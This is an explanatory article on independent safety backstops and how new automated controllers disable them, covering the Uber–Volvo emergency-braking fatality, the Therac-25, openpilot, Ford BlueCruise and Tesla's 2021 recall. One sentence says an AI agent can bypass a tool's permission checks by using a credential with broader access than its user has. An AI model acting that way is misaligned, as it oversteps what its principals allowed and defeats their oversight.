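# When a new automated controller disables the independent safety systems beneath it

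## What is an independent safety layer, and how can a new controller disable it?

An independent safety layer, or backstop, is a safeguard that can prevent or limit harm even when the system in charge of a machine is wrong. Examples include household fuses and the relief valves on pressure cookers. Such safeguards often outlast the equipment around them, and problems can start when engineers add an automated controller to a machine that already has a safeguard. The two may issue conflicting commands, or the safeguard may keep interrupting the controller unnecessarily. Someone then switches the safeguard off, lets the controller overrule it, or bypasses it. Engineers have done this in cars and aircraft. Developers now do something similar with AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through existing software tools.

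### A water heater with a bridged cut-out

An invented household example illustrates most of the terms. A family has an electric water heater with a thermostat that switches the heating element off at 60°C. On the side of the tank is a thermal cut-out, a small metal disc that snaps out of shape at about 80°C and breaks the circuit to the element until someone presses a reset button. An installer replaces the thermostat with a smart controller, which heats the water to 75°C at night, when electricity is cheap. The disc is old and imprecise, so every few weeks it trips at 75°C and the family wakes to cold water. On the third call-out, the installer bridges the cut-out, as electricians call it, by joining its two terminals with a short wire so that current reaches the element whether or not the disc has tripped.

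The smart device is the controller, the system that decides and commands what the machine does in normal operation. The cut-out was the backstop, and the cold mornings came from false activations, when a safeguard intervenes without real danger. For two years after the installer's visit, nothing goes wrong and the family is better off. Then the controller's temperature probe works loose from the tank and measures the air in the cupboard instead, so the controller keeps heating the water. This is a demand, an occasion on which the controller has failed and the backstop has to act. The disc trips at 80°C, as designed, but current still reaches the heater through the wire.

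Nobody in the house could have told from the hot water that the protection was gone. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety glossary, a failure in a backup system may stay hidden until a test, or until the system in front of it fails. People notice false activations at once. The installer was therefore weighing a nuisance that came up every few weeks against a loss of protection that might never be noticed, and such decisions tend to favor disabling the protection.

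A common-cause failure is a single cause that defeats both the controller and the backstop. Technical Safety BC, the safety regulator in British Columbia, investigated an example in which a heating boiler exploded at a townhouse complex. The boiler had a thermostat and a high-limit switch to stop it from overheating, but both relied on water to carry heat to their sensing bulbs. When the pump seized and the water in the heat exchanger boiled away, neither switch acted, although no one had bypassed them, and the burner kept heating the dry metal. Water then reached the hot exchanger, perhaps because the pump restarted, and flashed into steam. A corroded relief valve failed to let the pressure out.

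### What independence requires

*Independent Protection Layer*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, defines the term as a device, system or action that can stop a scenario from reaching its harmful end, unaffected by the event that started it or by any other layer. The IAEA definition of independent equipment is similar but adds that the "operation or failure" of other equipment must not impair it. The word "operation" matters because a new controller can disable a safety layer even when it works exactly as its designers intended.

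In practice, independence means keeping a few things separate between the two systems. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes them in its guidance on control systems at hazardous plants, and most of them also apply to the water heater.

A safety layer first needs its own sensor, because a backstop that relies on the controller's probe will act on the same wrong readings. The disc on the tank responds directly to the tank's heat. HSE still recommends comparing the protective system's reading with the control system's, which would have exposed the loose probe. The logic should also be separate, and preferably different in kind, because two copies of one program contain the same errors. HSE describes redundant processors of the same design that monitor each other as "extremely vulnerable" to this sort of failure.

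Power is less of a problem if the safe action is to remove it. A cut-out needs no electricity to break a circuit, but a backstop that pumps in cooling water depends on whatever drives the pump. The path to the actuator, the part that does the physical work, is easier to overlook. The disc sits in the heating element's own circuit. If it only signalled the controller to stop heating, it would depend on the controller to respond. HSE says a trip signal can normally act directly on the final contactor, the heavy switch that feeds the equipment, and warns that actuators are frequently the least reliable part of the chain.

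HSE expects a plant to have procedures for authorising, recording and reviewing every override of a protective system, and AIChE counts access security and management of change among the seven core attributes of an independent layer. In the water heater example, the person who could disable the cut-out was the one the family phoned whenever it tripped. A controller that can disable the safety layer beneath it is worse still, because whatever causes the controller to err may also cause it to disable that layer.

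Few real safeguards are separate in all of these respects, so independence is a matter of degree. HSE asks only that protective systems be "sufficiently independent". ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, calls for levels of defence to be independent of one another as far as practicable. It classifies the remaining dependencies as functional, such as a common power supply; spatial, as when one leak can reach both devices; or inherent in characteristics that the devices share. The sensing bulbs in the townhouse boiler had an inherent dependency because they worked on the same principle and needed the same water. An optional low-water switch, which that boiler lacked, would have detected low water instead.

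The usual rule in layer-of-protection analysis, a method for estimating risk in chemical plants, is to give a partly independent layer no credit. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* argues that this is too pessimistic and that treating such a layer as fully independent is too optimistic. It uses a gas pipeline example to find values in between. The objection seems right, since a cut-out on the same household circuit as the controller is still worth having. But adding copies of a layer does not remove a weakness they share. ONR points out that reliability does not keep rising as a designer adds identical parts, and that each additional relief valve is another that can open when it should not.

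### Defence in depth

Defence in depth, the practice of placing several protective layers one behind another, takes its name from the military. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in Depth*, a short history by the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, traces it to the French and German armies of the First World War, which dug connected trenches so that an enemy who broke the front line would meet another behind it. The engineers of the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, borrowed the imagery. Their "lines of defense" ranged from sealed fuel rods and shielding walls to a backup for the backup shutdown system, a "last ditch" device that would have destroyed the reactor to save its operators.

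In a 1957 report quoted in NRC (2016), the Atomic Energy Commission argued that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public unless "two additional lines of defense" also failed. The phrase "defense in depth" seems to date from about 1958, at Hanford, and the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, applied it to civilian reactors in a 1965 letter to Congress. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) acknowledges that people have used the phrase loosely ever since.

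The standard account is the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by the agency's advisory group on nuclear safety. It sets out five levels:

1. Conservative design and good construction prevent abnormal operation.
2. Control and monitoring systems detect faults and correct them.
3. Engineered safety features contain the accidents that the designers foresaw.
4. Accident management limits the ones they did not foresee.
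5. Emergency response outside the plant reduces the harm from any release.

The smart controller in the water heater belongs roughly at the second level and the cut-out at the third. The group calls the independence of the levels a key element. It also rejects an argument that anyone who disables a safeguard is likely to make, that having several layers justifies running the plant with one missing. The family's relief valve therefore does not justify the wire that disables the cut-out.

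The group also favours several independent levels because their reliability is easier to check. If each level has to be only moderately reliable, it fails often enough for engineers to count the failures and test their estimates against experience. A plant that relies on one nearly perfect system needs a failure rate too low to observe. Nearly three decades later, the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), written with small reactors in mind, found defence in depth still valid but called for stronger independence between the levels in practice.

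### Five ways to disable a safeguard

The simplest way to disable a safeguard is to switch it off. The installer did this with a wire, and Uber did it to Volvo's emergency braking in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

A safeguard can also be overridden while it still works. When two systems command the same brake, valve or heating element, a rule has to determine which command prevails, which engineers call arbitration. Suppose the cut-out and the smart controller both signal to one relay, and the relay's software ranks "heat" from the controller above "stop" from the cut-out. The cut-out still has power and passes its self-test, but it can't stop the heating while the controller signals "heat".

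Depriving the safeguard of input or time is a subtler way to disable it. A designer tired of false activations may smooth the temperature signal before it reaches the cut-out, or make the cut-out wait ten minutes before it acts. HSE notes that filtering can slow a sensor's response, and that add-on diagnostic software can divert a processor from time-critical work. Such a delay may be harmless in a water tank that heats over an hour, but in a car it can last until it is too late for braking to help.

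The new layer may also bypass the old one. If the installer adds a second heating element on a separate cable and lets the controller run it, the cut-out can still shut off the first element but not the second, which can then boil the tank. MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX function that pushed the nose down automatically, moved the stabilizer through a path that an older cutout in the control column did not interrupt. An AI agent can bypass a tool's permission checks if it uses a credential with broader access than the person it is working for has.

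The last way is for engineers to drop the old safeguard in a redesign because they expect software to do its job, which leaves no bypass wire to find. The best-documented case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces the design. Two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, were older machines with a computer added for convenience, and they kept their hardware interlocks, devices that physically prevent an action unless a safe condition holds. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer from the start and chose not to duplicate all of those interlocks. The company's March 1983 safety analysis left out software errors and put the chance that the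 computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, with no explanation for the figure.

Leveson and Turner warn against giving any accident a single cause, and much else was wrong here, including thin software testing and a manufacturer slow to accept that overdoses were possible. Still, the Therac-20 is close to a controlled comparison. It had the same software error that was behind the deaths at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, but it injured no one because it still had its interlocks. The interlocks also kept people from noticing the error. When an interlock prevents a program's mistakes from causing harm, the program looks better than it is, and engineers who then judge the interlock unnecessary are relying on a record that the interlock helped to produce. This is presumably one reason HSE wants protective systems to indicate every demand made on them.

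A hardware interlock that remains in place may not be independent. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### Borderline cases

A driver who turns off automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car when its sensors indicate an imminent collision, gives up protection. But a person, not a new controller, has disabled it, and that person knows about the choice and can reverse it in the same menu. If the car's software instead turned AEB off whenever an automated driving mode began, the driver might never learn of it.

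A safeguard that breaks, like the corroded relief valve in British Columbia, is as useless in an emergency as one that has been disabled. But testing the part on its own can reveal a fault in it and still miss that it has been bypassed. An inspector who takes the bridged disc off the tank and heats it on a bench will see it snap at 80°C and conclude that it works. Only an end-to-end test of the sort HSE recommends would reveal the wire. Here, that means heating the tank and checking that the element loses power.

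Replacing a safeguard with an equivalent one does not disable the safety layer, provided the replacement would still act when the controller is wrong. An electronic cut-out with its own probe and relay meets this condition, but a line of code in the smart controller that stops heating at 80°C does not, because it reads the same loose probe. After the accidents, AECL fitted the Therac-25 with a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after one pulse. Leveson and Turner describe the circuit as an independent safety mechanism, and that independence makes it a valid replacement whether or not it resembles the interlocks on the older machines.

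The townhouse boiler had no low-water switch because the switch was optional. That was an omission, perhaps a bad one, rather than a disabled safeguard, because no later controller played any part in it. The Therac-25 is harder to classify. Strictly speaking, nobody removed an interlock from it, since the missing ones had never been installed. It belongs with the disabled safeguards because its designers worked from an earlier machine that had the interlocks, reused software that had run with them in place, and left some of them out. The distinction is thin, because a firm starting from scratch could have built the same machine, with the same danger to patients. But because the earlier machine had the interlocks, leaving them out was a decision that someone could have questioned. Leveson and Turner therefore advise engineers to record the reasons for their design choices, so that a later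 modification does not undo one by accident.

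## What happened when Uber's test car ran with Volvo's emergency braking off?

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking (AEB) that could detect pedestrians, but it was off because Uber had arranged for it to shut down whenever Uber's own system was driving. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data and set out the sequence of events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

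Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with a new controller, an automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that performs the whole driving task. The ADS used a laser scanner (lidar) on the roof, eight radars and a ring of cameras, and it drove only on routes that Uber had mapped in advance. An operator employed by Uber sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Volvo's independent safety system, City Safety, combined a collision warning with automatic emergency braking (AEB) and used a separate radar and camera. Both functions worked when a person drove the car and switched off when the operator engaged the ADS.

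### The last six seconds

The ADS detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. It tracked her from then on but never identified her as a pedestrian. Data that NTSB investigators recovered show that its classification of her kept changing.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the ADS took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction |
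| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

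Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without that history, it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. By default, it predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, so it did not predict until the last moments that she would cross in front of the car. Even if it had correctly classified her as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted this, because it expected pedestrians outside a crosswalk to cross only if it had consistently tracked them moving that way. Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks. Its operators routinely encountered jaywalkers, and its training prepared them for this.

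At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds she had moved too far into the lane for that to work, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. It then held off emergency braking for one second. The car slowed slightly during that second only because it was due to turn right at the next intersection. With 0.2 seconds left, the ADS sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked after the impact.

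### Action suppression

Uber called the one-second delay action suppression. It applied whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) of more than 5 m/s³. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. If the danger remained and braking within those two limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If braking within the limits could not prevent it, the ADS sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

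Uber told investigators that it feared false activations from a system still in development. The fear was reasonable. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. NTSB does not attribute those collisions to sudden braking, but they suggest what needless hard stops in traffic might cause. In its final report, NTSB accepts that a short delay may be technically reasonable. It mainly criticizes the rule that followed the delay, under which the car braked firmly if it could prevent the collision and only gently if it could not.

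Whether a collision counted as preventable also depended on Uber's limits. Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 meters from Herzberg when the ADS detected the emergency, and at 0.92 g it needed about 21 meters to stop. Brakes take a fraction of a second to build up force, so full braking might not quite have stopped the car in time, but it would have come close. Under Uber's limit on jerk, braking would have built up so slowly that, even with no delay, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph, so removing action suppression alone would have helped only modestly.

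### Two decisions that press reports merged

Uber had made two separate decisions about emergency braking. It had Volvo's AEB switch off whenever the ADS was driving, and it restricted how the ADS itself braked in an emergency. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published in May 2018, describes these decisions in separate passages. The first lists City Safety among the Volvo functions that were off under computer control. The second relays Uber's explanation that emergency braking maneuvers were not enabled under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior."

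That explanation concerned Uber's own software, but many readers thought it referred to Volvo's. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018), a Reuters story, gave erratic behavior as the reason for disabling automatic braking "in the Volvo XC90." KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that the car did not slow down because its "built-in emergency braking feature was disabled." The mistake was easy to make because the preliminary report did not specify whose emergency braking it meant, and the final report would not come out for another year and a half.

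The two decisions removed different kinds of protection. Uber's limits on its own braking were settings inside the controller. Looser settings would still have depended on the perception software that had misread Herzberg for more than four seconds, so the ADS would have begun to brake for her 1.2 seconds before impact at the earliest. City Safety had its own sensors and logic, so it could have acted regardless of how the ADS classified her. Uber had some reason to restrain an immature controller that might brake for obstacles that weren't there. But a controller not yet trusted to brake hard needs a backup that is trusted to do so, and Uber had also switched off City Safety.

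### Why Uber and Volvo thought the systems incompatible

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report by the investigation's automation group, records two reasons the companies gave investigators for shutting down City Safety. Uber's radars and Volvo's used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. Also, the Volvo's brake module, which carries out braking commands, had not been designed to prioritize between commands if Uber's automated driving system and Volvo's automatic emergency braking both sent one. Neither reason was that City Safety braked too readily.

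The first problem, radar interference, also threatens independence. It could mislead the ADS and City Safety at once, a common-cause failure created by running the two systems together. The second problem is that the module had no rule for choosing between conflicting braking commands. Even the seemingly obvious rule, to obey whichever command brakes harder, has to be built into the module and tested, and nobody had done that. Volvo contributed to the shutdown arrangement by giving Uber the access to its driver-assistance systems that made the automatic shutdown possible.

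The final report acknowledges that Uber deactivated Volvo's system in response to real engineering problems. The investigators objected that Uber had not replaced the protection it removed. They found that the new system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the one it displaced. For instance, City Safety could brake to soften an impact it could not prevent, but the ADS would not.

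### Would Volvo's system have saved her?

Volvo simulated the crash with City Safety, its emergency braking system, switched on. Its engineers modeled 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road, changing her speed and angle to cover what the videos showed, and combined them with the car's known position and speed. In the model, City Safety detected that she was on a collision course when she was 50 meters away. It warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started to brake 1.4 seconds before. Assuming the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

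Braking delayed the simulated car long enough for the pedestrian to walk out of its path, so it did not have to stop to avoid her. Uber's software recognized the emergency only 0.2 seconds after the simulated AEB did. The two differed mostly in what they did next, since City Safety would have braked hard at once. The operator was looking down until about a second before impact, and City Safety's earlier warning, a sound at 2.5 seconds, could have made her look up sooner.

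There are several reasons to doubt the figure of 17 out of 20. Volvo was testing its own product with its own model, and it was a party to the investigation. The model assumed that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed and that the sensors were ideal, which is generous for someone in dark clothes at night. City Safety's pedestrian function was designed to work at up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the AEB would have activated. According to the final report, the function could also reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph. From 43 mph that leaves about 15 mph, so the simulated impacts at under 10 mph are hard to reconcile with the published limit unless it was conservative.

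Outside tests support the general result but not the exact numbers. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety center, recreated the crash on a closed course using a car of the same model and year and a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The European New Car Assessment Programme had tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology. At speeds of up to 37 mph, the car avoided an adult crossing the road. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, told Claims Journal (2018) that the death might not have occurred if Volvo's system had been able to intervene. The NTSB similarly concluded that a standard XC90 "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

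The simulation represents a standard Volvo, without Uber's radars transmitting on the same frequencies as the car's own. It is good evidence that Uber gave up valuable protection, but weaker evidence about what would have happened if Uber had left City Safety on that night and changed nothing else, because interference might have degraded both systems.

### The operator as the last safeguard

With Volvo's AEB off and Uber's own braking restricted, preventing a collision in an emergency depended on the person in the driver's seat. Until the fall of 2017, each car had carried two people. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes the second as a co-pilot, who looked out for abnormal driving, called out road signs and kept in touch with the base. Uber then installed a tablet that made it easier to log events, and gave both jobs to the driver. It told investigators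 this was an operational decision that let it put more test cars on the road. The final report treats the change as the loss of another safety layer, because a second person might have noticed the danger and would have reminded the driver to pay attention.

The remaining operator was not paying attention. During the roughly half hour the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. She said she had been attending to the tablet, but its data showed no interaction near the time of the crash, and records from a video service showed her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, which NTSB judged was probably enough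 to avoid or soften the collision.

Uber needed more than a better operator. The one in the car had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The investigators cite research, from settings including air traffic control and industrial monitoring, which finds that people are poor at watching for rare failures in an automated system and get worse as the system becomes more reliable. Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the video. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, so it had reason to know that the problem went beyond one person. Action suppression was also supposed to give the operator time to take over, but the car made no sound when it began. The alert came a second later, 0.2 seconds before impact, which was too late for anyone to act on.

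In its statement of probable cause, NTSB put the operator's distraction first. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The statement does not mention Volvo's AEB by name, but NTSB concluded in its findings that switching off the warning and braking systems without fully replacing them "removed a layer of safety redundancy" and increased the risks of testing on public roads. This order makes sense for explaining a particular crash, but an engineer deciding what to keep in the next test car has more to learn from the finding, because distracted operators are to be expected and Uber decided to leave them without a backup.

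Uber broke no federal vehicle standard by turning off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, because it was not required equipment in 2018. The company told investigators that every system the federal standards required stayed on while the automated driving system was in control, and the airbags and seat belt tensioners did remain active. Arizona required no application or safety review before a company tested an automated car with a person inside.

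### What Uber changed after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. An internal audit then recommended that its test cars have "an independent system that would automatically brake" in common situations where a collision was imminent. When testing resumed on December 20, 2018, the warning and automatic emergency braking in Volvo's City Safety system stayed on whether a person or the automated driving system was driving.

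Nine months after the crash, Uber and Volvo had dealt with both of the original obstacles. Uber had moved its radars to a frequency at which they still worked but no longer interfered with Volvo's. The companies had also agreed which system would take priority in different circumstances if both commanded the brakes. The incompatibility had been real, but engineering work could remove it, and Uber had tested on public roads before anyone had done that work.

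Uber also changed the controller. It phased out action suppression, first shortening the delay and then dropping it, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³ so that braking could build up faster. The ADS would now brake hard to soften a collision as well as to prevent one. It kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber replayed the crash with software from September 2018 and reported that the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Like Volvo's simulation, this was a developer's test of its own product, and Uber already knew which case the software had to handle.

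Uber also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. It limited test speeds to 25 mph, down from 45 mph, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters.

Because of those restrictions, the restarted testing provides only limited evidence about false activations, the original reason for action suppression. Uber told NTSB that neither false alarms nor unnecessary hard braking had increased since it removed the delay and made its other changes. That is encouraging, but it is the company's own account. A car at 25 mph needs less than a third of the stopping distance it needs at 45 mph, so the software has more time to confirm a hazard before it must brake hard. To resolve its original concern, Uber would have had to test the same software, with both systems active, at the speed the car was traveling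 on Mill Avenue.

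## Do today's cars keep emergency braking active under driving automation?

Today's cars usually keep automatic emergency braking (AEB) active under driving automation, though it depends on who added the automation. Ford says that current versions of its hands-free system work only with the car's AEB switched on. The add-on system openpilot leaves the factory AEB running in its standard release, but an experimental setting disables it on some Hondas and Subarus. The driverless taxi companies Waymo and Zoox describe their own collision-avoidance layers, and Waymo has said little about the AEB that came with its cars. US law does not yet require AEB on new cars, and regulators want to move the deadline for requiring it to 2031.

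### Openpilot and the car's wiring

The California company comma.ai sells a small computer with cameras that owners mount on the windshield. It runs openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that steers the car and, on some models, controls its speed, while the driver remains responsible. Openpilot is a new controller that the carmaker did not plan for, and it sends its commands through the steering, gas and brake interfaces that the carmaker installed for its own driver assistance.

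openpilot's *Integration with Stock Features*, part of the project's documentation, lists what the software replaces. On every supported car it takes over lane keeping and lane-departure warnings. On some it also takes over adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. It "should preserve" the car's other features, including AEB and forward collision warning.

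The exceptions are in the footnotes to comma's current list of *Supported Cars*, which has 332 entries. For 22 Honda and Acura entries, including the 2018–22 Accord and the 2017–22 CR-V, openpilot can control speed only as an alpha, or early test, feature. Turning it on disables both the braking and the warning in Honda's collision mitigation system. A similar footnote covers Subaru's EyeSight, and owners of those cars would lose AEB, lane-departure warnings and automatic braking in reverse.

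The reason is how the car's computers communicate. All the supported cars use a CAN bus, a shared line on which each computer broadcasts to the others. If openpilot and the factory cruise control both broadcast speed commands, the car receives conflicting commands and has no rule for choosing between them, so openpilot has to stop the factory commands. On some Toyotas, these come from the camera behind the windshield, where comma's device connects, and the device can block the cruise-control messages and pass the rest along. On others, they come from the radar, elsewhere on the network. The device can't filter those messages at the source, so it stops the radar unit from broadcasting, which also disables any emergency braking that depends on the unit.

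The list sorts Hondas by the connector they need, and the groups differ sharply.

| Connector | Example | What controls speed | Factory AEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nidec | Civic 2016–18 | openpilot | No loss listed |
| Bosch A or B | Accord 2018–22 | Honda's ACC, or openpilot as a test feature | Lost if the test feature is on |
| Bosch C | CR-V 2023–26 | Honda's ACC | No loss listed |

Whether an owner can use both openpilot's speed control and Honda's AEB presumably depends on which computer Honda's supplier assigned to send the commands, a choice made without openpilot in mind.

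In earlier versions of the project, some owners could make the same trade by unplugging a module. According to an old copy of the openpilot car list, owners of some Toyotas, including the 2018 Sienna, could get openpilot's speed control by disconnecting the Driver Support Unit. The list includes a warning that this disables AEB, and the same warning about a module in General Motors cars. In today's list, the 2018–20 Sienna keeps Toyota's own cruise control.

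*openpilot 0.9.0* introduced the test setting in 2022. According to its release note, an owner might want the setting because that version could slow for bends and stop at traffic lights only if openpilot controlled the speed. Comma warned that "frequent mistakes are expected" and kept the setting out of its release software, so an owner still has to install a development version to get it. When comma later made its own speed control standard on one group of Fords, it kept the factory AEB working.

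This policy protects most users. The few who get around it use comma's least mature speed control without the factory AEB as a backup. Uber did much the same in Tempe, although comma's users can read about the loss in the footnote. Comma may eventually offer a replacement, since AEB is among the longer-term goals of opendbc, its library for communicating with cars. If the replacement used openpilot's cameras and driving model, it would not be an independent layer because it would share their errors.

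Carmakers can also shut out add-on controllers. Several newer Toyotas, including the 2025 Camry, authenticate messages on their internal network as a security measure. This also makes it harder for an outside device to impersonate the cruise control, and openpilot does not yet support these cars.

### Ford's BlueCruise

BlueCruise is a factory system, so Ford could decide from the start how it and the AEB would work together. It combines ACC with lane centering and, on approved highways, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. They must still watch the road, and a camera on the steering column checks where they are looking. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode ran into stationary cars at more than 70 mph, and three people died. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that AEB was on in both Fords but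 did not brake in either.

The first crash happened at night on Interstate 10 in San Antonio. A car ahead of the Ford swerved out of the center lane to avoid a stopped Honda CR-V, and the Ford hit the Honda at about 75 mph. The Ford's driver had probably been using the navigation screen. Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. in Philadelphia, another Mach-E was traveling at 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The car in front again swerved, this time to avoid two stopped cars. This Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol and was probably also using a phone.

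The Philadelphia car recorded the last two seconds before its crash in more detail. Its forward camera did not identify a threat. The system that combines camera and radar data detected a vehicle twice, the second time 0.4 seconds before impact, when the Ford was about 13 meters away. Its confidence in the detection was too low for it to request emergency braking. It requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for any driver to react.

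Stopped cars are a known weakness of this technology. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but it also picks up overpasses and bridge supports, which can look like obstacles in the lane. Braking hard for these would be dangerous, so Ford's AEB requires high confidence from the combined camera and radar data before it brakes. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to brake for a stationary car in conditions like these.

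Ford also designed the cruise control not to slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving when the car is traveling above 65 mph, again to avoid false activations in fast traffic. At the speed of both crashes, the cruise control therefore would not brake for a car that was already stopped, and AEB was unlikely to recognize one. Both functions also relied on the car's single forward camera and its radars, so even with AEB left on, one scene that was hard for those sensors to interpret could defeat both.

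Few owners could have known this. The manual says that vehicle detection works up to the car's top speed and warns of weaker performance at night, but it does not mention that ACC ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph. The Mach-E also scored well in safety tests, but when Ford built these cars, US government tests of AEB against a stopped car went no faster than 25 mph, and European tests went up to about 50 mph. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety raised the top speed in its own test from 25 to 43 mph in 2025, still far below highway speed.

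NTSB also objected that a driver could turn off AEB and still engage BlueCruise. AEB came back on at the next start, the driver could not turn off the collision warning, and neither driver had disabled AEB. The board still called the option a safety risk, because turning AEB off removes a layer of protection when drivers tend to pay less attention. It recommended that Ford require AEB to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use in new vehicles. That seems right, because in the research the board reviewed, AEB and collision warnings prevented crashes or made them less severe, but systems that also steer showed no clear further benefit.

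Ford replied, in a news story carried by ArcaMax, that BlueCruise 1.4 and later versions already require AEB to be on. The two crashed cars had version 1.0, the newest software available for them at the time, so older cars may still allow BlueCruise to run with AEB off. Ford also said that AEB's performance was not found to be a factor in either crash. This is hard to reconcile with the board's statement of probable cause for San Antonio, which lists as a contributing factor the failure of the car's automation, "including its automatic emergency braking system," to detect the Honda.

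Ford also said that drivers can't use BlueCruise above 80 mph. But in the 2022 Mach-E, that limit applied only to hands-free driving. A driver who accelerated past it moved into a hands-on mode that worked up to 113 mph, and nobody has shown that the car's automatic emergency braking is effective at that speed. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, had three investigations of BlueCruise pending.

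### Tesla's 2021 recall

Tesla had the opposite problem in October 2021, when its cars' emergency braking activated without a hazard. The company had sent version 10.3 of its "Full Self-Driving" test software to a limited group of owners, who still had to supervise the car. Within a day, some reported false collision warnings and sudden braking.

In its recall report to NHTSA, which covered 11,704 cars, Tesla blamed a communication failure between two chips in the driving computer. The failure made the neural networks that interpret the camera video run irregularly, so they could miscalculate other vehicles' speed and cause the car to react when no collision was imminent. Tesla withdrew the update, reportedly switched off AEB and collision warnings on the affected cars while it investigated, and released corrected software within days.

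Turning off emergency braking for a day or two is defensible if it may brake hard on a highway for no reason, especially with a driver at the wheel. The update that led to the recall was meant to improve the controller, but it disrupted emergency braking because the two shared a computer and the software that interprets the scene. A bad update to Uber's driving software could not have done this to Volvo's City Safety, which was a separate system. Tesla's reported response also shows that a carmaker can now remotely disable a safeguard on thousands of cars overnight.

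### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has no human driver to step in if its emergency braking is disabled. Waymo, the largest US operator, has built most of its fleet from the Jaguar I-PACE, a production car with its own AEB. Waymo's safety reports describe separate collision-avoidance systems that monitor the road ahead of and behind the vehicle and can slow or stop it if the main system misses something. The reports do not explain whether Jaguar's AEB stays on while Waymo's system drives or, if it does, how Waymo resolves conflicts between the two.

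Zoox designed its taxi from scratch, so it had no carmaker's AEB to keep or remove. The company describes a collision avoidance system that runs alongside the main driving software, checks for obstacles in the vehicle's path and can make the vehicle brake.

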